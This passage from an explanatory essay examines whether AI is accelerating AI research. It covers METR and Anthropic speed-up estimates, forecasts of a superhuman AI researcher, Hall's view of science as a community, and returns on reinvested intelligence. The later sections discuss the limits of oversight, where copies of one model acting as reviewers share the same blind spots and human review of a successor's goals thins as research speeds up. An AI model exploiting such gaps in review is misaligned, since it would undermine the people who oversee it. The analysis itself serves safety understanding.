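2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. If both matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. The range is then four to nine times.
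3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain of about 12 times, but this is weak support because people find it hard to estimate such things accurately. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly for this reason and partly because the sample was small.

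### The work that people still do

If AI made researchers ten times as productive, they would spend only a tenth as much time on each result. The tasks that AI doesn't speed up can therefore have taken no more than a tenth of their time before. If choosing and designing experiments takes a fifth of their time, for example, researchers would get only five times as much done, even if AI did everything else instantly.

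Those tasks may still be the hardest to hand over. Models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but do less well on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is good.

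The gap in designing tests is especially important because self-improvement depends on being able to evaluate changes. For now, AI systems do much of the work of improving the next model, while people decide what counts as an improvement.

### Forecasts of full automation

Some forecasters expect people to lose this role soon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts a few days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before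 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

These forecasts depend heavily on METR's estimate, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. If the true overall figure is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, there is much less reason to revise the forecasts. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

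### A scientific community made of copies

Probably nobody at an AI company understands all of what the company builds. One team knows the chips, another the data and another the training program. Hall's reply to the bootstrap fallacy is that science has no obvious upper limit, even though every scientist does. This applies well to such a group, because a community keeps what its members learn and replaces its theories when they fail.

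Hall concluded that self-improving AI would need a whole community of systems as capable as research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the field's least developed areas. Language models became good at programming early, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start. A research community is also quicker to form with AI than with people. Hall estimated that only about 1% of people become scientists or engineers, but a company with one model capable of research can run as many copies as its chips allow.

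Hall thought that a single mind, however fast and long-lived, might get stuck in its ways. A scientific community avoids this because its members have different biases, and a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can be right when most of the field is wrong. Copies of one AI model lack much of this variety because they have the same weights and therefore many of the same biases.

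Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. Ten reviewers will all miss it about once in ten million cases if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they are copies of one model that always make the same errors. Real copies fall in between, because they can work from different instructions and evidence. A company can also mix models from several developers and include people among the reviewers. Experiments help most, because a failed experiment can correct a bias that every reviewer shares.

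### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Research may get harder even for a good scientific community as it uses up the easy ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the course of an intelligence explosion depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He thought the evolution of human brains counted against steeply diminishing returns, because natural selection kept favouring larger brains for millions of years.

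Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to double its AI's ability to do research, and each further doubling takes more work than the one before. The months that each doubling takes depend on how much harder the work gets and how much faster the laboratory can do it:

| Work needed for each new doubling | Research speed after each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
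| 1.5 times as much | 2 times as fast | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1.4 times as fast | 12 | 12.7 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| 3 times as much | 2 times as fast | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

Research gets harder in every row, but progress still accelerates in the first. The second row shows the effect of a shortage of computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the labour alone makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), so progress slows slightly instead of accelerating.

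Anthropic's figures give a very rough estimate of the current returns. If a 12-fold gain in labour doubled the overall pace, each doubling of labour raised the pace by about 21%. This return is modest, and the calculation relies on the staff's own estimate. But the loop can still accelerate if small improvements in the models add a lot of labour.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this is what has happened. He divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings imply about each:

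- **From better models to more research labour.** A moderate gain in capability produced a large gain in labour, so this stage is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From more labour to more research.** A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a lack of computing power blocks progress from the start, but the shortage could still become serious later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, which would make them hard to find without more chips.
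- **From more research to better models.** Some of the recent progress came from research being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning, so this stage looks slightly stronger too.

Davidson is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. METR reported no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year of faster progress can't show how returns will change once the easier ideas are gone.

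### What is left of the objection

The regress doesn't apply when a group with tools builds a new AI system, because no member needs a complete model of itself, the group or the successor. Premise 1 is still true in a weak sense, since the builders have to understand training well enough to choose promising experiments. AI companies already have that understanding, and AI systems are supplying more and more of it.

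There is still a serious possibility that research will get harder faster than the researchers get better, which would slow progress. But the same could happen in battery research or medicine, where nobody is trying to understand a mind. The cause would be a shortage of good ideas, and laboratories can measure whether that is happening.

The group is also weak at judging what it has built, especially the successor's goals and any work that a computer can't check. Faster research makes this harder. If AI multiplies a laboratory's output by ten and the same people have the same amount of time to review it, each result gets a tenth of the attention on average. The laboratory can have AI systems do more of the reviewing, but it would then depend on them for the kind of judgement in which METR still found them weaker than people.
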